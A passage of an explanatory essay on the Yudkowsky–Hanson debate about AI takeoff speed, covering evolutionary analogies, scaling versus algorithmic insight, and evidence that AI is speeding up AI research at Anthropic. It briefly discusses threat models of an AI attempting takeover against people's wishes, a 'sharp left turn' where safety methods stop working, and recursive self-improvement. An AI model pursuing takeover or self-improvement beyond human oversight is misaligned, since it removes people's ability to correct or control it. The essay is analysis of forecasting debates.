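The middle column describes Yudkowsky's fear, and the right-hand column describes Hanson's expectation that copying speeds up along with everything else. Today's lags of a few months are consistent with both columns, because they come from a period when ability grew slowly enough that a few months didn't matter much. Only some kinds of copying would speed up. Hiring a rival's researchers and building a data centre take months or years, however fast the models improve. Distillation is done by computers, so an AI might learn from its rival's answers within days, if the rival still lets outsiders see them.

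## Does evolution's record carry over to deliberate engineering?

How much a lead matters depends on how fast the leader improves, and Yudkowsky expected very fast improvement partly because of the hominid record. Applying that record to AI assumes that engineers will meet the same jumps natural selection did, a premise he never stated in general form. Many other people rely on this premise too. According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, the short time it took humans to rise from apelike ancestors is the usual evidence for sudden progress in AI.

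### What selection favoured in chimpanzees

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) is the best-known attempt to explain the human jump without concluding that AI will take off suddenly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, thought it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build a slightly worse AI before anyone built an overwhelmingly powerful one, and he expected the worse one to have almost as large an effect. He called this a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The name is misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today.

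Christiano thought chimpanzees were the best argument against his view, because they look like a slightly worse version of humans but have almost none of our effect on the world. He answered that a chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on inventing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so there was little selection for those abilities. Simple changes that would have greatly improved them may have been available for millions of years without spreading. When an animal's way of life changes, the benefit of a skill can rise very quickly, and selection can then make those improvements in a short time.

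He added that selection acts mostly on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on what they know, even though their group benefits enormously. A trait also cannot spread because it will help distant descendants. So human dominance was largely a side effect of changes that spread for other reasons.

Christiano inferred that progress is smooth in whatever a process selects for and can be abrupt in everything else. AI developers select for usefulness, so they have every reason to find early any simple change that would make their systems much more useful. The AI that corresponds to a chimpanzee will therefore already be very useful. He thought such an AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018.

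Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, illustrated the idea with a hypothetical about his own education. If he spent years studying physics and then needed abstract algebra for work on relativity, he would learn algebra very fast. Someone who tracked only his algebra would see a sudden leap, even though his progress in physics had been steady.

Some experimental evidence suggests that selective breeding can quickly strengthen a trait that natural selection did little to improve. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farm foxes for tameness, letting only the friendliest reproduce. After ten generations about 18% of the pups eagerly sought human contact, and after twenty about 35% did. The founding foxes came from fur farms, where breeders had probably already made some of them calmer. A change in temperament may also be much easier to produce than a new mental ability.

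### How easily could chimpanzees have become cultural?

According to the wiki page *Changing selection pressures argument*, Christiano's reply got its name from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who examined it in 2020. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo split the reply into two questions: whether simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether humans will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs. He put the probability of yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second, and stressed that these estimates were very rough.

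Ngo assumed that chimpanzees have fairly good memory, abstraction and social skills, and that what they lack is language, imitation and teaching. Even parrots, which can form words, have nothing like a simple language of their own. He considered three explanations and estimated the chance that each was the most important:

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's estimate | What it suggests about AI |
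|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful to an animal whose other abilities are below the human level | 40% | Progress may be sudden, because usefulness itself rises steeply |
| Culture would be useful, but selection does not directly favour it | 45% | Progress may be smooth, because developers can aim at it directly |
| Cultural skills are too complex for such an animal to acquire | 15% | Progress may be sudden once the other abilities are in place |

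The 40% estimate draws on Lewis and Laland's simulations, in which small gains in copying accuracy made traditions last much longer. Ngo also mentioned the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's idea that brains grew to handle larger social groups, where culture is probably more useful.

Ngo gave 45% to Christiano's explanation, which is that selection might not favour language even where everyone would gain from it. Language is useless to a lone speaker, a listener has to worry about deception, and an honest speaker may get nothing in return. But chimpanzees and other animals do sometimes help one another, and helping can start among relatives and spread from there. Ngo found it hard to see why animals would evolve that kind of generosity but miss the larger benefits of simple culture. He still kept his estimate high because he could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few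 thousand years of strong artificial selection, or only about a hundred generations.

He gave a combined probability of 55% to explanations under which an engineer who aimed directly at intelligence might also see a sudden rise in it. This leaves the chimpanzee evidence weaker than Yudkowsky needed, but it still gives his view some support.

Readers of Ngo's post disagreed about which answers helped which side. One reader multiplied the two estimates, reasoning that if Christiano needs a yes to both questions, he has a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% chance of being right, which leaves 85% for Yudkowsky's argument. Ngo replied that after several layers of argument he was no longer confident that they were arguing about the right thing, so he had moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. The multiplication also assumes that the answers are independent, and Ngo thought they were closely related. If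 the route to intelligence has many sudden jumps, clever developers might still find a gradual path around them, and if the route is smooth, careless developers might still cause a jump by accident.

Shah objected that simple changes obviously existed, because humans evolved. He thought the issue was whether developers would fail to look for them. He read Christiano as arguing that evolution had not been selecting for culture at all, an argument that does not depend on how good evolution is at finding improvements.

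Ngo then restated the question as a thought experiment. If somebody bred monkeys by choosing, in each generation, those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, would their descendants advance much more smoothly than our ancestors did? Shah thought so, provided that the breeder could also reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly the other way. The thought experiment isolates the point in dispute better than either of his original questions. If the monkeys would advance smoothly, the human jump came from what natural selection favoured. If not, it came from something about minds, and engineers should expect a jump too.

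### What developers might overlook

Christiano's reply also fails if AI developers neglect simple improvements for long periods, as natural selection did. Ngo thought such neglect quite likely. Interest in neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, fell sharply after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book, *Perceptrons*, in 1969, and took many years to recover. Ngo also suspected that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted that it would be hugely valuable to chimpanzees.

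Ngo expected Christiano to answer that technologies rarely leap ahead of their past trend, even when a field has overlooked a big idea, a claim for which AI Impacts had collected evidence. He replied that machine learning differs from most technologies because people contribute only high-level ideas and training shapes the details of a system. People understand those details poorly, so they can easily miss something important.

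The supply of computing power was also growing exponentially, and Ngo asked whether it substitutes for ideas or multiplies their effect. Suppose an overlooked idea raises the quality of a design from 1 to 2. The table compares finding it early, with 1 unit of computing power, and late, with 100.

| Computing power | Ability = quality + computing | Ability = quality × computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | from 2 to 3 | from 1 to 2 |
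| 100 | from 101 to 102 | from 100 to 200 |

If the effects of computing power and a new discovery add, growth in computing makes a late discovery hardly noticeable. If they multiply, each year of delay makes the eventual jump larger. Ngo tentatively guessed that AI had moved from the adding case towards the multiplying one as researchers stopped writing specialised knowledge into their programs.

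His most interesting objection was that developers do not select directly for usefulness either. They train a system on something they can measure and hope that other abilities follow. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict the next piece of a text, and it also learned to translate and do simple arithmetic. Those skills were side effects of the training, as science was a side effect of selection among apes, so they could in principle appear abruptly. Christiano had already granted that this happens within single training runs, but he denied that it happens to the field as a whole, where many teams test many systems and build on whatever works.

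Ngo also mentioned a reason to side with Christiano. An animal must be good at everything it needs to survive, so having half of the abilities needed for hunting and gathering is useless. A program that does half of a job is still valuable, because people can do the rest. This seems right to me about the market, but an AI attempting a takeover against people's wishes could not rely on them to fill its gaps.

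Shah questioned whether incompetent developers would make jumps more likely. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap because physicists understood atoms very well. Ngo's scenario requires developers to overlook improvements for long enough that a large unused gain builds up, and then to be perceptive enough to find it all at once.

### Yudkowsky against Christiano

By then Christiano had become the main defender of gradual progress, although he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes him as having taken over the role from Hanson. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage on a chat server, and the two then argued for about two hours.

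Yudkowsky thought chimpanzees were nearly useless for technology because their intelligence is not general. Building a nuclear plant takes nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which no animal's ancestors ever needed. Selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals happened to produce a brain that could learn them all. He granted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim at generality from the start, but argued that the human case is still evidence about which minds are possible. Chimpanzees carry only genes that did well in the life of an ape, and a fairly small number of additions led to competence in a huge range of new subjects at once. He concluded that there must be designs where a small change has that effect, whatever selection was favouring at the time.

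Christiano's essay contained a Bayesian answer to this, meaning one based on how far new evidence should change a probability. Let p be the chance, judged before looking at humans, that his story about neglected abilities is true. If it is true, a jump like ours is no surprise, even if minds normally improve smoothly. The smooth view therefore gives the human jump a probability of at least p, and the jump can multiply the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view by at most

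1 / p

Suppose someone starts with a one-in-three chance, or odds of 1 to 2, that intelligence naturally comes in leaps. If p is 0.5, the human case at most doubles the odds, raising the chance to 50%. If p is 0.1, it can multiply the odds by ten, raising the chance to 83%. Yudkowsky replied that theories designed to excuse an inconvenient fact often have a low prior probability. I find Christiano's story plausible enough to put p well above 0.1, because traits that help groups more than individuals are hard for selection to favour.

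Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about when AI would overtake people at improving AI. Christiano imagined a system that doubles the speed of all AI research, perhaps followed by another doubling after six months and another after three. He saw no reason to expect that AIs would already be doubling their ability every ten seconds when they first overtook human researchers. He compared this to predicting that culture will be infinitely fast, when the obvious forecast is that culture overtakes genetic evolution once it is equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history the two had been equally fast. He said that humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI within about 10,000 years, a very short time by evolutionary standards.

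A reader of the exchange turned this comparison into a forecast. *Homo erectus* appeared about 2 million years ago, life began about 3.77 billion years ago, and the field of AI was 65 years old, so an AI at the level of *erectus* should precede one at the human level by

(2 million / 3.77 billion) × 65 years ≈ 12.6 days

The result depends on the starting date. Counting from the first animal brains, some 600 million years ago, gives eleven weeks. Converting evolution's timetable into an engineer's requires knowing which part of the earlier history corresponds to engineers' work.

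Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how investment affects the chance of a surprise. Christiano expected surprises in fields where few people had invested. He attributed the success of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, to a large laboratory entering a field previously led by individual programmers. He thought that by the time AI could transform the world, companies would have spent so much on it that no cheap, large gains would remain. Yudkowsky answered that inventors often succeed outside the areas where most people are investing. His examples were the Wright brothers' aircraft, which took a tiny part of all spending on transport, and Fermi's nuclear reactor, which took a tiny part of spending on military research.

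Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for events to bet on and found few. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, would be worth less than $10 million a year at first and then double annually, reaching $160 million by 2025 if it started at the full $10 million. Yudkowsky said he might be willing to bet on "literally anything else but that". In December 2025 Anthropic reported that its programming tool, Claude Code, had reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion six months after its public release. Growth was much faster than Christiano guessed, though it came through a series of competing products, as he had expected.

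Later that year, Christiano also put the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this outcome roughly twice the probability Christiano had, so it favors his view by a factor of about two. That is some evidence, but far too little to show that AI will leap as hominids did.

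Yudkowsky has kept using the comparison. He and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, point out in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that human brains contain no engineering module that chimpanzee brains lack, and suggest that AI might cross a similar threshold without anyone recognising it beforehand. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares relied on a sudden leap in ability but hardly argued for it.

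### Observers and lucky planets

Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a billion, everyone able to ask how it evolved would live on a planet where it did. The human record might therefore reflect extraordinary luck, and engineers who expected the same success would be judging their odds from a sample that includes only successes.

In their 2012 paper "How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?", Carl Shulman, who had written a guest post for the 2008 debate, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom tested the argument that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to do so before long.

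Part of their answer uses a result that Hanson had worked out in the 1990s. Suppose that intelligence requires several steps in a fixed order, and that each would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. On almost every planet the process fails. On the rare planets where it succeeds, the steps turn out to be spread fairly evenly through the available time, and a step that would normally take ten times the planet's life takes no longer, on average, than one that would take twice its life. If n such hard steps happen within a period T, the chance that a particular gap between neighbouring steps is shorter than t is

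1 − (1 − t/T)ⁿ

With five hard steps in four billion years, the chance that a given gap is six million years or less is about 0.75%. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky used this reasoning to conclude that the change from apes to humans was too quick to be a hard step. Producing an ape might have taken luck, but he thought our ancestors' progress after that had been about as easy as it looks.

This supports his inference that the search for better brains did not become steeply harder on the way to the human level. But it assumes that the wait began with apes. If the hard step was an unlikely trigger, such as the right mixture of hands, diet and social life in an animal with a reasonable brain, the wait may have begun with much earlier animals. The same formula gives a 56% chance that a gap is 600 million years or less, so a trigger that took that long to arrive would be quite ordinary. The rapid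 change in the last few million years would then have followed the trigger.

Shulman and Bostrom also looked for abilities that evolved more than once. Crows, elephants and octopuses solve problems well, and our last common ancestor with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago. We would exist even if octopuses were stupid, so selection effects do not distort the evidence from their intelligence, which suggests that good animal brains are not a rare accident. We have no second case of the step from such brains to human intelligence. Relatives of today's dolphins had brains large for their bodies about 15 million years ago and never developed technology, though their lack of hands makes them a poor test.

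How much to correct for luck depends on a dispute in probability theory. Some philosophers hold that people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who exist, which does not remove the problem. Others think that one's own existence is evidence for theories under which there are many observers, which makes it more likely that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection from luck is either wholly answered or moderately weakened, depending on which view is right.

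Even if human evolution was lucky, Yudkowsky can still point to humans as proof that a vastly more capable mind exists within a few million years of evolution from an ape. But the possibility of luck undermines any estimate of how often such a mind lies close to a weaker one. A developer who tries designs at random therefore can't count on finding a cascade, though developers, unlike evolution, can also study the human brain.

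### Did culture release something that AI has already used?

Another objection accepts that the human jump was sudden but attributes it to a peculiar feature of evolution. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to the prediction that AI will suddenly become much more general, at a point where safety methods will stop working. Soares had named this event the "sharp left turn", and people who predicted it often cited human evolution.

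Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, distinguished learning by genes from learning by brains. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a generation, while natural selection makes one. For most of animal history, nearly everything that brains learned disappeared when they died. Once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it, culture could move about 100,000 times faster than genes. He held that individual brains had improved smoothly throughout, and that human progress surged because people kept more of what earlier generations had learned.

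AI developers don't waste computing power like that. They spend most of it on one large training run, which Pope compared to a lifetime of learning, and relatively little on trying alternative designs. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 partly with models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. Companies do discard their old models, but each new one is much larger. If every leading model takes four times as much computing as the last, all its predecessors together took

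1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

as much as the newest. Reusing all of that work perfectly would add only a third, and human culture had a factor of many thousands to exploit.

Pope concluded that evolution should not count as evidence about AI at all once we know why human abilities surged and that AI lacks the cause. He compared AI developers who worry about the evolutionary precedent to car makers who study a rival whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. He still thought a fast takeoff was possible if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data, but he expected either change to produce a smaller jump than culture had, and one that was easier to study beforehand.

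Pope's argument is strong as arithmetic but doesn't fit the history well. Many animals already pass on more than genes: young ones imitate their parents, mothers give them useful microbes, and beavers leave dams. Chimpanzees have traditions, so the speedup should have begun with them, unless something about human brains or human life made transmission far more valuable. Apes raised in human homes also had access to what people know but learned little of it. Humans didn't speed up when Pope's numbers suggest they should have, either. Stone tools grew more complex slowly, which is hard to square with a process 100,000 times faster than evolution. Passing on knowledge between generations was evidently not enough, and until someone explains what else was needed, the human surge remains weak evidence for a sudden AI takeoff.

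Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a different reply in January 2025. Humans went from the Stone Age to a world economy by working out new knowledge themselves, whereas language models got most of their knowledge from text that humans had already written. If Byrnes is right, the human ability that mattered was open-ended discovery, and an AI that acquired it could advance rapidly even if its makers had wasted no computing power.

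Today's language models also discard some of their learning. They can work out a great deal during a long task, but their parameters normally stay fixed, so most of it is lost when the task ends unless someone saves it in notes or uses the record for later training. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that an AI able to learn on the job could pool the experience of all its copies across the economy, and might quickly become a superintelligence without further advances in algorithms. That would resemble the release Pope described, on a smaller scale. But Patel expected a broken early version to come first, because companies have a strong incentive to sell such an ability as soon as it partly works.

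## Has AI progress come from new designs or from scale and accumulated data?

Yudkowsky attributed most of humans' lead over chimpanzees to better algorithms in the brain, so he expected the right algorithms to matter far more than powerful hardware in AI too. He roughly estimated that a mind as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson credited the human lead to accumulated culture, so he expected machines to become capable through many small innovations, a vast stock of content and cheaper hardware.

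### Why Hanson doubted powerful insights

In his summary of the 2011 debate, Hanson described what a local takeoff would require. One team finds a powerful insight into the architecture of thinking and builds an AI around it. That AI must then find more such insights faster than all the other teams that share their results, taken together. He did not count fast chips or code that a program can rewrite, because every competing team has those. He gave five reasons to think that powerful insights are rare:

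1. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Ideas with wider uses are rarer, and they usually need many small supporting ideas before they work. Intelligence covers nearly all mental tasks, so an idea that improved all of it would have to be extraordinarily wide.
2. Whatever change in the brain set humans apart seems mainly to have helped innovations to spread.
3. Older AI researchers commonly say that new architectures turn out to be rearrangements of earlier ones.
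4. Douglas Lenat, who built the self-modifying program Eurisko, concluded from it that AI mainly lacked content.
5. Most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods harder, or when engineers combined many small contributions. One example was Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* earlier that year.

Hanson also answered some of Yudkowsky's evidence from human psychology. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which might point to a single mechanism that a designer could improve. He thought the pattern could equally come from the chemistry of the whole brain, or from people having children with partners of similar ability. Yudkowsky had also cited the many mistakes in human reasoning. Hanson replied that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost, so cheaper computing would reduce the mistakes without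 a new design.

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson listed fifteen reasons to doubt a local intelligence explosion. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reprints the passage, in which he compared such an explosion to "a super-villain comic book plot". He also wrote that the overall architecture of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in sixty years of research, and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. A reader complained that the studies Hanson cited support these claims less strongly than his wording suggests.

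### Eurisko and Cyc

Eurisko is best known for helping Lenat win a national war game tournament in 1981, in which players designed fleets of spaceships. The program helped him choose a fleet made up mostly of slow, heavily armed ships. He won again the next year, after the organisers had changed the rules. When Eurisko stopped improving itself, Lenat decided that it had too little knowledge to build on. He reasoned that a system can learn faster the more it knows.

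In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a database of common knowledge that people enter by hand. A typical entry links "Bob" to "engineer" by the relation "works as", and a program draws conclusions from long chains of such entries. Its owner, Cycorp, has claimed about 25 million entries. In 2008 Hanson called the scope of the database spectacular and said he would expect serious AI projects to import it if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought.

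Yudkowsky thought Cyc had almost no chance. He proposed replacing all the English names in an AI program with random strings of letters and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before. He thought Cyc would keep only a little logic and perhaps the ability to count, because the connection between the word "engineer" and actual engineers existed only in its readers' minds.

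Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it had too little content, or the wrong kind. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Cycorp still has customers, but the developers of today's language models didn't need its database.

Lenat's view that AI needs an enormous amount of human knowledge has held up better than his plan to enter it fact by fact. Language models also depend on such knowledge, but they get it by learning to predict text. This partly supports Hanson's view that content matters, but not his hope that people could supply the content without first finding a good general method of learning.

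### Old methods on larger machines

Hanson's remark about running old methods harder describes the start of the current boom well. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The basic design dated from the 1980s, but the team could now train a large version in under a week on two graphics processors, using 1.2 million labelled photographs.

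Developers kept scaling up. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took more than half a million times as much computation as training AlexNet. GPT-3 had nearly the same architecture as its predecessor, GPT-2, but more than a hundred times as many parameters.

Algorithms improved quickly too. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, while the computation used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. The team attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to computing power and 5 to 40% to algorithms. The figure for computing power includes much of the effect of data, because longer training runs usually use more text.

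In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify which ideas produced the algorithmic share of AI progress. Ho's trend implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient over the period. Gundlach's team tested many innovations in small models, added estimates from other research, and could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, so most of it did not show up in small experiments.

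This finding is the best evidence for Yudkowsky in the record, because one architectural insight, the transformer, outweighed the many small ones. But only developers with enormous computers could get its full benefit, and they got it gradually. In 2017 the transformer raised the best score on a standard test of English-to-German translation from 26.4 to 28.4 out of 100, which looked at the time like a good year's progress.

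Hanson had also argued that no single insight could help with everything. *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), notes on his talk with staff at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains why. He thought the brain consists of many modules with different structures, and that a single task may use many of them. If a task spent equal time in each of a hundred modules, doubling the speed of one would shorten the task by half a percent. He also pointed out that Google's advances had given it a large advantage in its own industry, but a small one relative to the world economy.

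Staff at Open Philanthropy thought instead that a few insights might let an AI learn quickly how to do many things. The finished system could be as complicated as Hanson expected, but a small set of learning algorithms would have produced that complexity. Language models turned out much closer to this view. Developers used the same training procedure for translation, programming and arithmetic rather than building a separate module for each, though specialised parts may well form inside the trained network. So Hanson was largely right about what a capable system contains, but he underestimated how simple the method for producing it could be.

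### Scoring the debate in 2023

In 2023 a LessWrong reader scored the predictions in the debate's e-book that later events seemed to have settled. He thought Hanson did a little better. The table lists his verdicts and the main difficulty with each.

| Question | Verdict in 2023 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc promising? | Yudkowsky was right to say no | Cyc still has some uses |
| Would programmers' AI arrive before brain emulation? | Yudkowsky ahead, slightly | Both men gave very wide ranges of dates |
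| Would AI projects share content and improvements? | Hanson was right to say yes | Separately trained models still can't easily merge what they know |
| Would progress need much more computing power? | Hanson was right to say yes | Someone had to invent methods that could use it |
| Would AI need human knowledge? | Unclear | Go programs and language models point in opposite directions |
| Would a simple design work across many subjects? | Unclear | Neither man clearly predicted it |

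Readers disputed the verdict on computing power. One imagined sending modern chips back to 2008 without the research papers, or the papers without the chips, and thought the papers would have been more useful. Another distinguished between finding a mind and running it. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and a good desktop of 2008 could do perhaps 5 × 10¹⁰ a second, so training GPT-3 on it would have taken

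(3 × 10²³) / (5 × 10¹⁰) = 6 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 190,000 years

Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. A small model with 7 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per word or part of a word, which that desktop could in principle do in less than a second. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the model fits into 3.5 gigabytes of memory.

Such a model is much weaker than the best ones, so Yudkowsky's estimate remains unproven. But the distinction explains where his reasoning from the brain went wrong. The size of a brain indicates how much computation it takes to run a mind, but natural selection spent hundreds of millions of years searching for one. Yudkowsky expected insight to let engineers search with little computation, but so far they have used a great deal.

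Yudkowsky's best case on human knowledge is AlphaGo Zero. In 2017 DeepMind's program learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that centuries of accumulated human skill would not hold AI back. Hanson answered that he had always allowed that narrow tools could advance quickly without much content. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game, started by imitating human players.

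Language models learn from a large part of everything people have written, and they are much closer than Go programs to the general intelligence that Hanson and Yudkowsky were discussing. They therefore deserve more weight as evidence, and this favours Hanson. But developers now also have these models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. In mathematics and programming, a growing part of what a model learns comes from its own attempts, which is how AlphaGo Zero learned.

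Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had proved him right about simple designs, because Hanson had expected programmers to train AI separately for many subjects. He recalled arguing that humans design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". A reader searched the e-book for this argument and could not find it. Others replied that Hanson's admiration for Cyc was enough to show he had expected a lot of custom engineering. One commenter concluded that if people still argue about who was right after the events, the predictions may have been closer to astrology than forecasting. That is too harsh for the predictions about Cyc and computing power, but fair for several of the others.

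### What each man has changed

In a September 2021 reply to comments by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Yudkowsky admitted that AI based on deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the picture I argued to Hanson". He concluded from this that reality can be more extreme than the part of his theory he feels sure of, and he did not count the error in Hanson's favor.

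In the same exchange he distinguished two ways AI could advance suddenly. Its ability may climb steeply just because developers enlarge a model or train it for longer, or an AI that becomes capable enough will improve itself to superintelligence. He felt sure of the second for an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and less sure for less capable AIs. In 2008 he had based his confidence mainly on self-improvement.

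He still thinks a human-level mind needs little hardware. He told Richard Ngo that recent results had used huge amounts of computation largely because of the researchers' own "cognitive limitations", and that better methods exist in principle. That may be true, but nobody can check it until somebody finds such a method. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares guard against progress through either more computation or better methods. They propose strict international limits on how many advanced chips anyone may gather without monitoring, and a ban on publishing research into more efficient AI methods.

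The admission about deep learning also weakens his original scenario in one respect. If progress depends on scale, a small team with a clever idea has a much harder time leaving everyone else behind, though a very large company with the same idea could still do it.

Hanson has revised less. In 2012 he reported asking AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that pace the whole journey would take

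20 / 0.10 = 200 years, or 20 / 0.05 = 400 years

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He conceded that AlphaGo was a "lump", a jump out of line with smooth progress, but said that computing had produced lumps of similar size for seventy years. He used citations to estimate how lumpy research is. The most cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations, and this pattern holds in every field, including mathematics.

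Lumpiness mattered to Hanson because it determines how much warning people get. If AI will arrive in one unpredictable step, and the average wait is two hundred years, it has a half-percent chance of arriving next year. If it needs thousands of small steps and most remain undone, the chance for next year is close to zero. He thought the second description fit better, and said he would be very surprised if any broadly experienced researcher claimed to be almost there. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, cut his estimate of the time until general-purpose AI from 20–50 years to 20 or less.

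Hanson restated his forecast in 2023. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to his post, quotes him as expecting a transition sometime in the next few centuries that would last about a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months or faster. In 2008 he had given a doubling time of a week to a month. In a recorded 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he again said that AI might take about a hundred years to match people, judging by how slowly machines take over human jobs. Shapira preferred to look at how many subjects AI could handle and how well.

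Shapira also used Hanson's own theory of growth to argue against him. If growth depends more on spreading innovations than on making them, a single large AI should grow extremely fast, because its parts can exchange ideas almost instantly. Hanson had partly anticipated this in 2016, when he told Open Philanthropy that a large community of AIs might advance faster through something like cultural evolution, though he noted that computers had long been able to share knowledge easily.

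Hanson's forecast of at least a century now looks like the weakest part of his case. He warned in 2019 that past experience would stop being a guide if the field's tools and problems changed, and they did. Yudkowsky had made a similar point to him in 2008 about extending old trends. Job losses may yet come as slowly as he expects, but they lag behind what the technology can do.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

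Yudkowsky's scenario requires AI to improve the process that improves AI. Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024 on three of four measures of ability, where reasoning models such as o1 brought a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth, based on programming tasks with only five attempts each, showed no acceleration. More computation per answer, more training by trial and error and other changes came within a few months of each other, so nobody can credit the speedup to one of them. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose analyses Wiblin (2026) recommends in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, attributes most of the recent gains to the extra computation per answer, which is more a matter of scale than of insight.

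Progress in public models has not clearly sped up again since. The best score on Epoch's combined index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to the rate of 15 points a year after April 2024. Anthropic's Mythos looked like an exception, but Todd cautioned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large training run.

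The evidence from unreleased models is different. Between August and October 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this figure is very uncertain. If the guess is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

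The doubling is imperfect evidence because it may hold only for tasks that a computer or a model can grade, and because Anthropic may have understated its past progress, making the earlier pace look slower than it was, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Still, it surprised some specialists. The blogger thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

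Anthropic's employees gave far higher numbers, saying the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

Even an accurate figure for one person's output would overstate the company's progress. In July METR (2026) worked out what would happen if AI let researchers who used to spend half their time coding produce eight times as much code. If they still divide their time equally, and the value of their work depends on code and other work in a standard way, their output rises by

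8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The number is much smaller than 8 because the rest of the job has not become faster. It would be even smaller if the extra code were wordier or less important than the old code.

Anthropic's statements show how unsettled the question is. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that the company issued a day apart in November. In one, Anthropic said that its model Mythos 5.2 probably does not meet the company's threshold of doubling the pace of progress through AI-assisted research. In the other, an amended stock-market filing, it said that it has met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build.

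### How far the feedback could go

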